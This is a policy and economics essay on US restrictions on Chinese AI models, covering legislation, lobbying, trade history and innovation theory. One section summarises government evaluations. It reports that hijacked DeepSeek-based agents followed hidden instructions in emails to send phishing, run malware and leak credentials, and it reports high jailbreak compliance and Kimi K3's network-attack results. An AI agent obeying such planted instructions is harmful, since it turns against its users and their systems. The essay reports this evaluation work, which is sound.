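Members of Congress have proposed wider bans for almost two years. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, and 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass it. That June, a bipartisan group introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would have a federal council publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would keep agencies from using the listed AI, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan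 Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* notes that the bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

Two proposals from 2026 would also affect American software companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October. It would stop federal agencies from buying restricted Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's new defense bill would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten named companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The ban would also cover "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, merging or distillation.

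Cursor's Moonshot-based coding model would almost certainly count as a derivative. Distilled models are harder to classify. Nvidia, for example, trained some of its open Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1. If officials read "substantially" broadly, the rule could exclude some of the American open models that Congress wants agencies to use instead.

None of the three stand-alone bills appears to have become law, since the two House committees were still recommending a federal ban in their November report. By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Section 1651 was only in the Senate version, so it will become law only if the pending final text includes it.

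### What government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has tested several Chinese models. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is the most relevant to whether agencies should use Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

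The result that most supports a ban concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. This danger exists even if DeepSeek's engineers meant no harm and an agency using the model never sends DeepSeek any data.

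CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more to a company with a public chatbot than to an agency whose only users are its own staff, and either can add its own filters. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

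CAISI found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, so an agency that had to give up DeepSeek in 2025 may have lost little. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates", which shows the department had a message to promote, but the hijacking and jailbreaking gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason. However, those gaps apply to DeepSeek's 2025 models, and a rule that names ten companies also needs evidence about the other nine.

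The published tests of Kimi models provide little evidence about whether the models endanger the people who use them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics in November 2025, and found that the model was the best from China at its release but behind the leading American ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 only on hacking, with results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

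| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32% | 24% | significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | step 17 | step 11 | step 28.5 |

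K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that K3 could break into small, weakly protected systems once someone had given it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

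These results concern what hackers might do with K3. The assessment did not cover hijacking or backdoors, which could harm a company or federal office that uses the model. CAISI has published much better evidence for restricting DeepSeek's 2025 models than for restricting K3, the Kimi model that revived talk of a ban.

### The measures of 2025 that the administration dropped

The Trump administration considered going beyond government devices in 2025. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, described four efforts:

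- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about Chinese developers, which in practice would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
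- That summer, Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation stopped all of these measures. The liability order might have been the most effective. No host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw, so careful companies would have stopped offering Chinese models or charged more to cover the risk. That would have raised c, the price at which customers can get the rival's model, without a formal ban.

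In June 2024, the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The ban did not punish people who kept using the software, but it cut off updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. Downloaded weights keep working without updates, so a similar ban on a model would affect new versions and paid services much more than copies already in the country.

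A rule against merely possessing or running weights would face other problems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in a report carried by Slashdot, that a ban is ultimately impossible because the weights are freely available online, and that it could raise First Amendment free-speech issues. "Impossible" is too strong, because although the government could not stop a hobbyist, large companies would obey a law even if officials rarely checked.

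By July 2026 some of the officials who had opposed the 2025 measures had left, but Axios' sources no longer expected an outright ban. One described the pressure as "slower and more durable", made up of procurement rules, threats of an Entity List designation and public campaigns against companies that use Chinese models. The NSA joined in an advisory about Chinese developers that September, but MeriTalk reported that it was about distillation rather than the dangers of using the models.

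### Why listing Zhipu did not stop Americans using its models

Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but eighteen months later Hugging Face openly used the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. This contradicts one of Axios' sources, who said that adding developers to the list would effectively cut off American access to their models unless users got a license.

The Entity List restricts only what Americans send to a listed company, such as chips or controlled technology. Export rules do not cover downloading GLM-5.2, because the model goes from Zhipu to the user. They also generally do not cover information that is already public, so an American developer can post a fix for Zhipu's code online without a license.

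Listing a company can still discourage others from doing business with it. If an American cloud company wanted to work with Moonshot on making K3 run faster, its engineers might have to share controlled technology, which would require a license if Moonshot were listed. Lawyers and banks also tend to treat listed companies as a risk. Listing would therefore threaten Moonshot's hosting deals more than it would threaten free downloads of its models. Listing did not keep Zhipu from building good models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

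Treasury sanctions would be much stronger than the Entity List, because in their strictest form they forbid Americans to do almost any business with the target. Their effect on open weights would depend on the license, so Washington could block K3 more easily than R1. A cloud company could keep offering R1 without dealing with DeepSeek. But to earn money from K3, Moonshot requires large hosts to sign an agreement and pay it a share, which American hosts could not do under sanctions.

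So far the threats have not led to action. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. By 15 October it had listed none over distillation, according to Zhou. Analysts told KrASIA in August that both governments were reluctant to spoil a September meeting between Trump and Xi. Anthropic's own defenses may also have reduced the pressure to act. The company said in October that new measures had cut the reasoning distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99%, and David Sacks suggested that such defenses made government action less necessary.

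### How much demand the bans remove

No public figures show how much Chinese AI government offices used before the bans, but it is possible to set a rough upper limit on what the leading companies gain. In Menlo Ventures' survey of American firms, closed sellers would have earned nearly a quarter more if the firms had bought all their open-model tokens at closed prices. Chinese models received 89% of the spending on open models, so replacing only those would add about 21%. If a ban covers a share g of American AI use, the most it can add to closed sellers' revenue is

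gain = g × 21%

This assumes that government offices would otherwise use Chinese models as much as private firms do. Employment shares give a rough estimate of g. Federal civilian workers make up a little under 2% of Americans on a payroll, and workers at all levels of government make up about 15%. The shares for contractors and suppliers in the table are guesses.

| Who stops using Chinese models | Assumed share of US AI use | Largest possible gain for closed sellers |
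|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 2% | 0.4% |
| Federal agencies and their contractors' government work | 5% | 1% |
| All levels of government and their contractors' government work | 20% | 4% |
| The same, plus suppliers that drop Chinese models for all customers | 40% | 8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 21% |

The real gains must be smaller, because many agencies would never have chosen a Chinese model and some would switch to an American open one. The bans now in force are also narrower than those assumed in the table, since nearly all of them name only DeepSeek. The current bans have probably added well under 1% to the leading companies' sales. The larger effects depend on suppliers, who may find it simpler to maintain one version of a product for all customers than a separate one for the government.

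### Whether private buyers have been deterred

Some lawyers have described the Pentagon's rule as wider than it is. WilmerHale told clients in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI systems domiciled in China, but the mandatory part covers only DeepSeek and High Flyer. A contractor that relied on this summary would have given up Alibaba's Qwen as well. Businesses that can't easily tell what a rule covers have reason to avoid any model it might cover.

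Congress has also pressured individual companies. On 29 April 2026, House committees wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere, asking how they had chosen Chinese models and requesting their communications with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash got a letter in July. Answering Congress brings legal fees and bad publicity, which could easily outweigh the savings from a cheaper model.

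Even so, use kept growing. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, the period when most of the bans on its app took effect. Among the firms Menlo surveyed, open models' share of tokens also grew in the year to September 2026. The survey came two months after Bessent threatened to blacklist Moonshot, yet the company's Kimi models took most of the firms' spending on open models. This suggests that the threat did not frighten many buyers.

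Use might still have grown faster without the bans, and DeepSeek's downloads came from all over the world. Pressure may also lead companies to hide their use of Chinese models instead of ending it. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) first finding is that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy but much of this use is hard to track.

Concern about data can also push private buyers toward Chinese open models. Pierre Baque, whose company Neural Concept makes design software for manufacturers, told KrASIA that many manufacturers use these models because they don't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with critical data. A carmaker that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers exposes fewer secrets than one that uses an American online service.

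A better test of deterrence would compare companies that sell to the government with similar ones that do not. If section 1651 becomes law, Anysphere will be an early example. Defense contractors write software with its Cursor editor, so Anysphere would have to build them a separate version, replace the Moonshot model for everyone, or give up those customers.

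## When protection replaces innovation and when it adds to it

Even a complete ban on Chinese models would add no more than about a fifth to what closed sellers earn from American businesses. A company could spend that money on a larger training run, or keep it and take longer over its next model. Economists have studied this choice in other industries since the 1960s. In much of their work, the choice depends mainly on how much a protected company could still lose by falling behind.

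### Rent-seeking and rivals' costs

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that economists had underestimated the harm from tariffs and monopolies. They counted the purchases that customers gave up because of higher prices, but left out what companies spent to obtain a tariff or monopoly and what others spent to resist it. He compared this to theft, in which the stolen money only changes hands but the burglar's tools and the victim's locks are a real cost to society.

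Anne Krueger gave the practice its name, rent-seeking, in a 1974 paper on countries that rationed imports through licenses. She estimated that import licenses in Turkey were worth about 15% of national income in 1968. She noticed that when officials handed out licenses in proportion to factory size, companies built larger factories than they needed so they would get more of them. Rent-seeking can therefore raise investment without producing anything useful, so higher spending by a protected company does not prove that it is innovating more.

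Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises the market price by more. The company does not have to drive anyone out of business, or sell at a loss first as a predatory pricer must. The leader can charge c + d, where c is the price of the rival's model and d is the premium for a better one. If a testing requirement adds $1 per million tokens to c and $0.40 to the leader's own costs, the leader earns $0.60 more per million tokens.

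The leader collects that $0.60 on its current model and would collect it on a better one too, so it doesn't change the return on research. An improvement that raises d by $1 still earns the leader an extra $1 per million tokens. But if the requirement also sends some of the rival's customers to the leader, the leader earns that extra dollar on more tokens, which makes research more profitable. Protection that only raises prices may make research less profitable, since customers buy fewer tokens when prices rise.

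### Why a secure monopolist may innovate less

*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the debate to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in the 1940s that companies innovate to earn temporary profits. If rivals can copy an invention at once, nobody has a reason to fund its development. Schumpeter also thought that competition leaves companies with less money for research. That matters only when a company cannot raise the money from investors.

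Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because it already earns a monopolist's profit. Suppose a company without rivals earns $60 million a year, and a better product would raise that to $100 million, a gain of $40 million a year. A newcomer that earns nothing today and could use the invention to take over the whole market would gain $100 million. John Hicks had made a similar point when he quipped that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life," a line quoted by Griffith and Van Reenen.

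Richard Gilbert and David Newbery objected in 1982 that a monopolist may innovate to keep a newcomer out. Often the newcomer's product would not be good enough to take the whole market, so the two companies would share it. If each then earned $30 million, the established company would earn $100 million with the invention and $30 million without it, making the invention worth $70 million to it and only $30 million to the newcomer.

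Both arguments are correct, but they describe different situations, and protection can move a company from one to the other. Once the government keeps the newcomer out, the established company earns $60 million even if it does nothing, so the value of the invention falls from $70 million to $40 million. Arrow's argument is about a monopolist that feels safe, and a ban on a company's only serious rival is likely to put it in that position.

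Big British companies do seem to innovate to stay ahead. In earlier work with Richard Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found that companies with a larger market share innovated more. A company's stock price also rose more after an innovation if its market share was already large. But innovation also increased in industries that became more open to imports, so size seems to help most when competitors are a real threat.

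### Close rivals and distant ones

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined these ideas in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) by asking how far apart the companies in an industry are. Two companies with equally good products might each earn 40 if they compete gently, and a company that pulled ahead would earn 100, a gain of 60. If they compete fiercely, each might earn only 10 while level, and a company that pulled ahead might earn 90, a gain of 80. Fierce competition makes innovation more attractive here because staying level earns so little. Aghion and colleagues call this escaping competition.

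A company that is far behind, by contrast, is more likely to give up when competition gets tougher. It earns close to nothing either way, and catching up would gain it 40 under gentle competition but only 10 under fierce competition.

Because of these two responses, innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U. When competition is weak, companies have little reason to pull ahead, so in many industries they stay level with each other, and more competition makes them innovate more. When competition is strong, one company soon gets ahead. Most further innovation then has to come from the companies behind it, and more competition discourages them.

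Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how low profits were relative to sales. Patenting peaked near the middle of the range, where profits were about 5% of sales after allowing for the cost of capital. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and found the same shape. When they used research spending instead of patents, they had much less data and the result was not statistically significant.

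On this theory, shielding an industry from competition reduces innovation when competition is already weak (left of the peak) and increases it when competition is intense (right of the peak). Profits cannot show which side AI is on. OpenAI's 2024 loss would indicate extreme competition by this measure, but a company can also lose money because it is investing heavily in growth.

### A small model of a race

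A simple model, a version of the contest Tullock described in 1980, shows how different kinds of protection can push a leader in opposite directions. The numbers are invented for illustration.

A leader spends x on a race against a rival that spends a fixed amount y. The winner gets a prize V, and the leader's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, x/(x + y). Its expected profit is

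V × x/(x + y) − x

The leader should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize. An extra dollar adds Vy/(x + y)², and setting this equal to 1 gives the best choice:

x = √(Vy) − y

With V = 100 and y = 16, the leader spends 40 − 16 = 24. Closing a market to the rival raises V, here to 144, because the leader gains more customers if it wins. Denying the rival inputs such as chips lowers y, here to 9.

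| Policy | Prize V | Rival's effort y | Leader's best effort x | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| Market closed to the rival | 144 | 16 | 32 | 67% | 64 |
| Rival denied inputs | 100 | 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| Both | 144 | 9 | 27 | 75% | 81 |

Closing the market tends to add to racing, because the leader has more to win and so races harder. Denying rivals inputs tends to replace racing, because the leader can spend less and still win more often. The leader's profit rises in all three cases, so we can't infer from a company's wish for protection whether it plans to slow down.

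The result for inputs holds only while the leader is ahead, meaning it outspends the rival. If the rival spends 49, the leader's best response is to spend 21. If the rival's spending is cut to 36, the leader's best response rises to 24, because catching up has become more realistic. Chip controls might therefore lead an American developer to race harder if it had fallen behind China, but to relax if it was ahead.

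The result for market closure depends on what the leader earns if it loses the race, because V is the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing. The table assumes that a loser earns nothing. If the closed market instead protects the leader so well that it earns 144 if it wins and 63 if it loses, V is only 81. Like Arrow's secure monopolist, the leader then has less to gain from winning, and its best effort drops to 20, below the 24 it spent with no protection.

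### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the rival's reaction. If the rival could choose its effort, it would pick 16 in the first case if winning were worth about 67 to it. Closing a market lowers that value. If it falls to 48, the rival cuts its effort to 9 once both companies have adjusted to each other, and the leader spends 27 instead of 32. If it falls to 36, the leader spends only 23, slightly less than before the ban, so a ban that discourages the rival enough can slow the leader too.

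The rival's government might instead make up the loss. If it paid for the rival to spend 25 in the race for the larger prize, the leader's best effort would rise to 35.

The model also has only one leader. When n equal companies compete for the same prize, each does best to spend

V(n − 1)/n²

With V = 100, four companies spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. If the government shuts one of them out, the other three race harder and spend 22.2 each, but the total falls to 66.7. Going from two companies to one cuts total spending far more, because the last company has no rival to beat and spends nothing on the race.

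The table also leaves out the chips that export controls free up for American buyers. If these chips made computing power a fifth cheaper, the leader in the third row would buy slightly more than the original 24 units but spend less money. In the model, protection would then replace spending but not computing power.

### Lobbying in the United States and Italy

*Lobbying Behind the Frontier* (Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi, 2021) studied how American companies responded to a surge of Chinese competition. It covered 3,212 large companies in 241 industries from 1999 to 2017, a period that includes China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and compared the growth of Chinese imports in each industry with the growth of companies' federal lobbying. Imports also rise when Americans want more of a product, so the paper used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to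 isolate the part that came from China's growing capacity.

When imports grew by the average amount, lobbying rose by about 31% in each three- or four-year period. The increase was concentrated among companies below their industry's average in sales, staff or research spending. Among companies with below-average sales, an extra 1% of import growth led to about 0.8% more lobbying. The estimate for those with above-average sales was slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out that they also lobbied more.

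Bombardini and colleagues suggest two reasons. For a company far from the technological frontier, innovation is expensive and lobbying is cheap by comparison. Competition also leaves fewer companies in the industry, because the weakest close and the strongest move on to products that China doesn't make. The few that remain can lobby together more easily, since none can count on the others to lobby for it. The steel industry increased its federal lobbying spending from $4.8 million in 2000 to about $12 million in 2018, while its production hardly changed.

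The 31% figure depends on the unit used to record spending. The study measures changes in the logarithm of spending, and because zero has no logarithm, it treats companies that spent nothing as if they had spent $1. A company that starts lobbying with $50,000 then counts as an increase of 10.8. If the researchers had recorded spending in thousands of dollars, the increase would be 3.9. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The study also did not measure how innovation changed. Bombardini and colleagues think the stronger companies probably responded by innovating, but they infer this from theory and other research.

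Among the 20 largest employers in each regional industry in Italy, by contrast, the company at the top employed the most politicians for its size but had the fewest patents. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) calls this the leadership paradox. The study combined records on all Italian companies, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 with patent and election data. Local politicians in Italy often keep a private-sector job while in office, and the study counted a company as politically connected if it employed at least one. An earlier version (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018) reported that 45% of companies with more than 100 workers were connected.

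The paradox does not show that political connections caused companies to innovate less. Large companies in the United States also innovate less for their size, and a company might hire politicians because it has run out of ideas. For a better test, the researchers looked at elections decided by such small margins that the winner was close to random. Companies connected to the winning party then grew faster than those connected to the losing party, but their productivity did not grow faster.

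*Connecting to power*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, estimates that connections raised Italy's total output by 1.2% by helping companies through red tape, but reduced the present value of output by 3% by protecting established companies from newcomers. The researchers derived both figures from a theoretical model fitted to the data and call them back-of-the-envelope estimates. Much of the loss occurs because better companies never replace the old ones, an effect that would not show up in the leaders' own research budgets.

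### Chinese imports and patents

If protection encourages innovation, then import competition should reduce it. The best-known studies of China's export boom disagree about whether it did.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found that competition from Chinese imports reduced innovation in the United States. They matched patents to companies and compared industries with more and less exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007, using the same eight countries to isolate China's part in the change. For each percentage point that Chinese imports gained relative to the American market, companies' patents fell by about 1.4% and their research spending by about 1%. The effect on patents is clear only after adjusting for computers and chemicals, because computer makers were already patenting much more before the imports arrived and chemical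 makers were not. Two other methods, based on changes in trade policy, gave similar results.

Import competition reduced patenting most at weaker companies. Patents fell by 2.4% for each percentage point of import competition at companies with little capital per worker, and hardly at all at those with a lot. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided companies by sales per worker, profitability and debt, but those differences could have been due to chance. If protection has the opposite effect of import competition, it would have preserved research mainly at the weaker companies and changed little at the strongest.

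*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015) reached the opposite conclusion for 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, companies in that industry took out 3.2% more patents. They also used more computers and became more productive, while companies with less advanced technology shrank or closed. The researchers checked this using the end of Europe's quotas on Chinese textiles. The quotas dated from a system that began in the 1950s, so recent changes in technology are unlikely to have determined which products they covered.

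The European patent result has since come into doubt. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found coding errors in one of the study's checks. After they corrected the errors, Chinese competition had either no significant effect on patents or a negative one. They also objected to the study adding one to every company's patent count to handle companies with none. Many recent applications were still pending when the data were collected, so average patents per company appeared to fall by 94% between 2000 and 2005, both in the textile industries most exposed to China and in the others. Because the exposed companies had fewer patents to begin with, adding one turned these equal declines into 39% for the exposed companies and 63% for the rest, which made Chinese competition appear to help patenting.

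In *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) answered that the criticism concerned one of nine results. Their findings on computers and productivity do not depend on patent counts, so Chinese competition may still have pushed European companies to modernize. On patents, the American study is more reliable than theirs.

Autor and colleagues suggest that both could be right. American industries tend to have wider gaps between their best and worst companies than European ones. In the theory of Aghion and colleagues, competition discourages innovation by companies that are far behind and spurs it in companies that are level with their rivals. The same imports could therefore reduce innovation in the United States and increase it in Europe.

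### The memory-chip agreement of 1986

American chipmakers went through a similar dispute in the 1980s. By 1985 Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba made most of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and prices had collapsed. Intel, which had brought the first successful DRAM chip to market, decided that year to stop making DRAM. In June 1985 Micron, a small company in Idaho, filed an antidumping complaint, and the industry's trade association asked the government to act against Japan under Section 301.

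In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement in which Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost in the United States and elsewhere. The Commerce Department set each company a minimum price based on its production costs. A side letter included an expectation that foreign companies would supply a little over 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics because he judged that Japan was not honoring the agreement.

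Micron went from losses to a profit of nearly $100 million in 1988, kept developing new generations of memory and is now the only large American memory maker. Protection seems to have added to innovation at Micron by keeping the company alive. But most of the American companies that had left the memory business did not come back. In 1989 seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, planned a joint memory maker called US Memories. They gave up in January 1990, after prices fell and computer companies declined to invest.

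The agreement also helped the rivals it was meant to restrain. Japanese companies sold at higher prices and kept the difference, which gave them more money for their next chips. American computer makers paid more and complained of shortages. Samsung, a Korean company the agreement did not cover, expanded while prices were high and was the world's largest DRAM maker by 1993.

The agreement contributed little to Intel's own innovation. Japanese competition had already pushed the company to turn to microprocessors, which made it the world's largest chipmaker in the 1990s. This looks like a case of innovating to escape competition, though Intel did it by switching to a different product rather than by making better memory.

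The agreement's effects are hard to separate from those of other events. The yen rose sharply against the dollar after 1985, which made Japanese chips more expensive anyway, and demand for computers boomed in 1988. The clearest lesson is that the form of protection matters. A minimum price for Moonshot's models would likewise let Moonshot earn more on every token it sold to Americans, whereas a ban would take those sales away. Either policy would leave an opening for developers in third countries, such as France's Mistral.

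### How far this carries over to AI

American manufacturers lobbied because they had fallen behind, but OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead when they asked for restrictions, which makes them more like the Italian market leaders. The resemblance is limited because each has at least one other American company close behind. Even without K3, a leader that slowed down would lose customers to the other American companies. The gap between winning and losing would stay large, so closing the American market is more likely to add to racing than if one company had the market to itself.

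The leading AI companies also compete for customers outside the United States. Unlike a steel mill, which can keep an old plant running for protected customers at home, an AI company trains a model once and sells it around the world. Competition from K3 in Europe or Asia would therefore still give it a reason to improve the model that Americans use. It could charge Americans more in the meantime, so protection might replace price cuts at home but leave research much as it was.

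Chip controls are the closest match to the model's case in which rivals are denied inputs. They are the measure most likely to let a leader race less hard, at least against its Chinese rivals. If the leaders mainly race one another, the effect on their pace would be small, because controls on China don't weaken OpenAI as a rival to Anthropic.

By contrast, action against distillation lets a company keep the profit from an improvement for longer before others catch up, as a patent does. Schumpeter's argument implies that this encourages research. But it also weakens the rival, which in the model reduces the leader's effort, so the result is near the last row of the table. Since copying probably accounts for only a modest part of what Chinese models can do, neither effect should be large.

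The older studies provide little evidence about timing because they measured changes over periods of several years. They mostly used patents, which reveal little about AI companies that keep their methods secret. AI companies also depend more on expectations. Investors might lend them more as soon as a ban looks likely, long before it brings in any revenue.

Funding could matter more than incentives. In the model, the leader can pay for its best level of research effort, but OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors for much of what they spend. If a lack of investor funding is limiting their research, extra revenue from protection would go into research even if the prize stayed the same. Google can pay for research out of its search profits, so the same protection should change its spending less.

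## What the leading companies did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The leading companies lobbied more after R1, and more again after K3. There is little sign that any of them competed less hard because they expected the US government to deal with their Chinese rivals. Spending rose after both releases, OpenAI cut prices, and the companies kept releasing new models. But most of these trends had started earlier, and the companies had asked for far more protection than they had received. Their conduct is therefore better evidence of how they behave while seeking protection than of how they would behave once they had it.

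### Who lobbied, and about what

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO counts about $37 million in lobbying spending by the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

That total is a poor measure of how hard the leading companies have sought protection. It includes Nvidia, which lobbies against the chip controls that Anthropic wants. Companies also have to list the issues they lobbied on but report a single sum for all of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much they spent lobbying about Chinese rivals rather than copyright or data centers. Looking at each company separately helps somewhat.

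| Lobbying, $ million | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 0.22 | 0.43 | | |
| January to March 2025 (R1) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 3.0 | |
| April to June 2025 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| October to December 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.56 | 1.0 | | |
| April to June 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.25 |

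Most of Anthropic's figures come from its filings, as listed in the Legilist database. The others come mainly from Axios' quarterly counts, starting with Axios (2024). Nvidia's latest figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

Anthropic's lobbying more than doubled in the first full quarter after R1. OpenAI's rose by only about a tenth (Axios, 2025), even though R1 competed most directly with OpenAI's o1. If fear of DeepSeek had driven the lobbying, OpenAI should have reacted at least as strongly. Anthropic had other reasons to lobby that spring, including a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was debating and Amodei publicly opposed.

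AI lobbying was also growing long before R1. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. By 2025, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on AI. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 3 lobbyists for OpenAI in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

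K3 has a similar problem as an explanation, because it appeared only in mid-July and Anthropic had already spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covered the first quarter, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline while it negotiated, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic listed "export controls" among its lobbying issues that quarter. Some of that lobbying was presumably about chips for China, but some may have been about getting its own models back on sale.

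Lobbying rose further after K3. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, cites official filings showing that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter, nearly $6 million in total. To set a record, Nvidia must have spent more than the $1.9 million it spent in the summer of 2025. That means its spending grew by at least $650,000 from the second quarter, which is about 40% of the three companies' combined increase. So a good part of the rise after K3 came from a company that was fighting the chip bills in Congress.

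POGO's total is higher than the total in these filings. Its growth rates also imply about $6.1 million for the spring of 2026, when the three companies reported $4.4 million. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, compared with $840,000 in the company's filing. Both POGO and the Examiner may be adding fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which a company's own total should already include. POGO's growth rate is more reliable than its dollar amount, because the filings also show a rise of more than 50% from a year earlier.

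The companies' lists of lobbying issues show that they wanted different things. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls and the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia lobbied on "export control reform", according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act. The two chipmakers spent $3.4 million on all issues that quarter, more than three times as much as Anthropic. Axios mentions copyright, cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy among OpenAI's issues for the spring of 2026, but not export controls. Of the three leading companies, only Anthropic has reported lobbying that clearly includes holding back Chinese developers.

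Google's lobbying hardly changed. It spent $3 million in the quarter R1 came out (Axios, 2025) and about $3.6 million in the spring of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta, the biggest lobbyist in the technology industry, spent $5.9 million in the quarter K3 came out. That was almost the same as a year before. The large increases came from young companies that had barely any presence in Washington before, so part of what looks like a reaction to Chinese models is probably just the normal growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

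Anthropic's lobbying has grown much more slowly than its revenue, which rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. In the summer of 2025, the company spent about $720 on lobbying for every $1 million of revenue. By the spring of 2026, when its revenue was about $11.6 billion, that had dropped to $170.

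### Why lobbying cannot crowd out research

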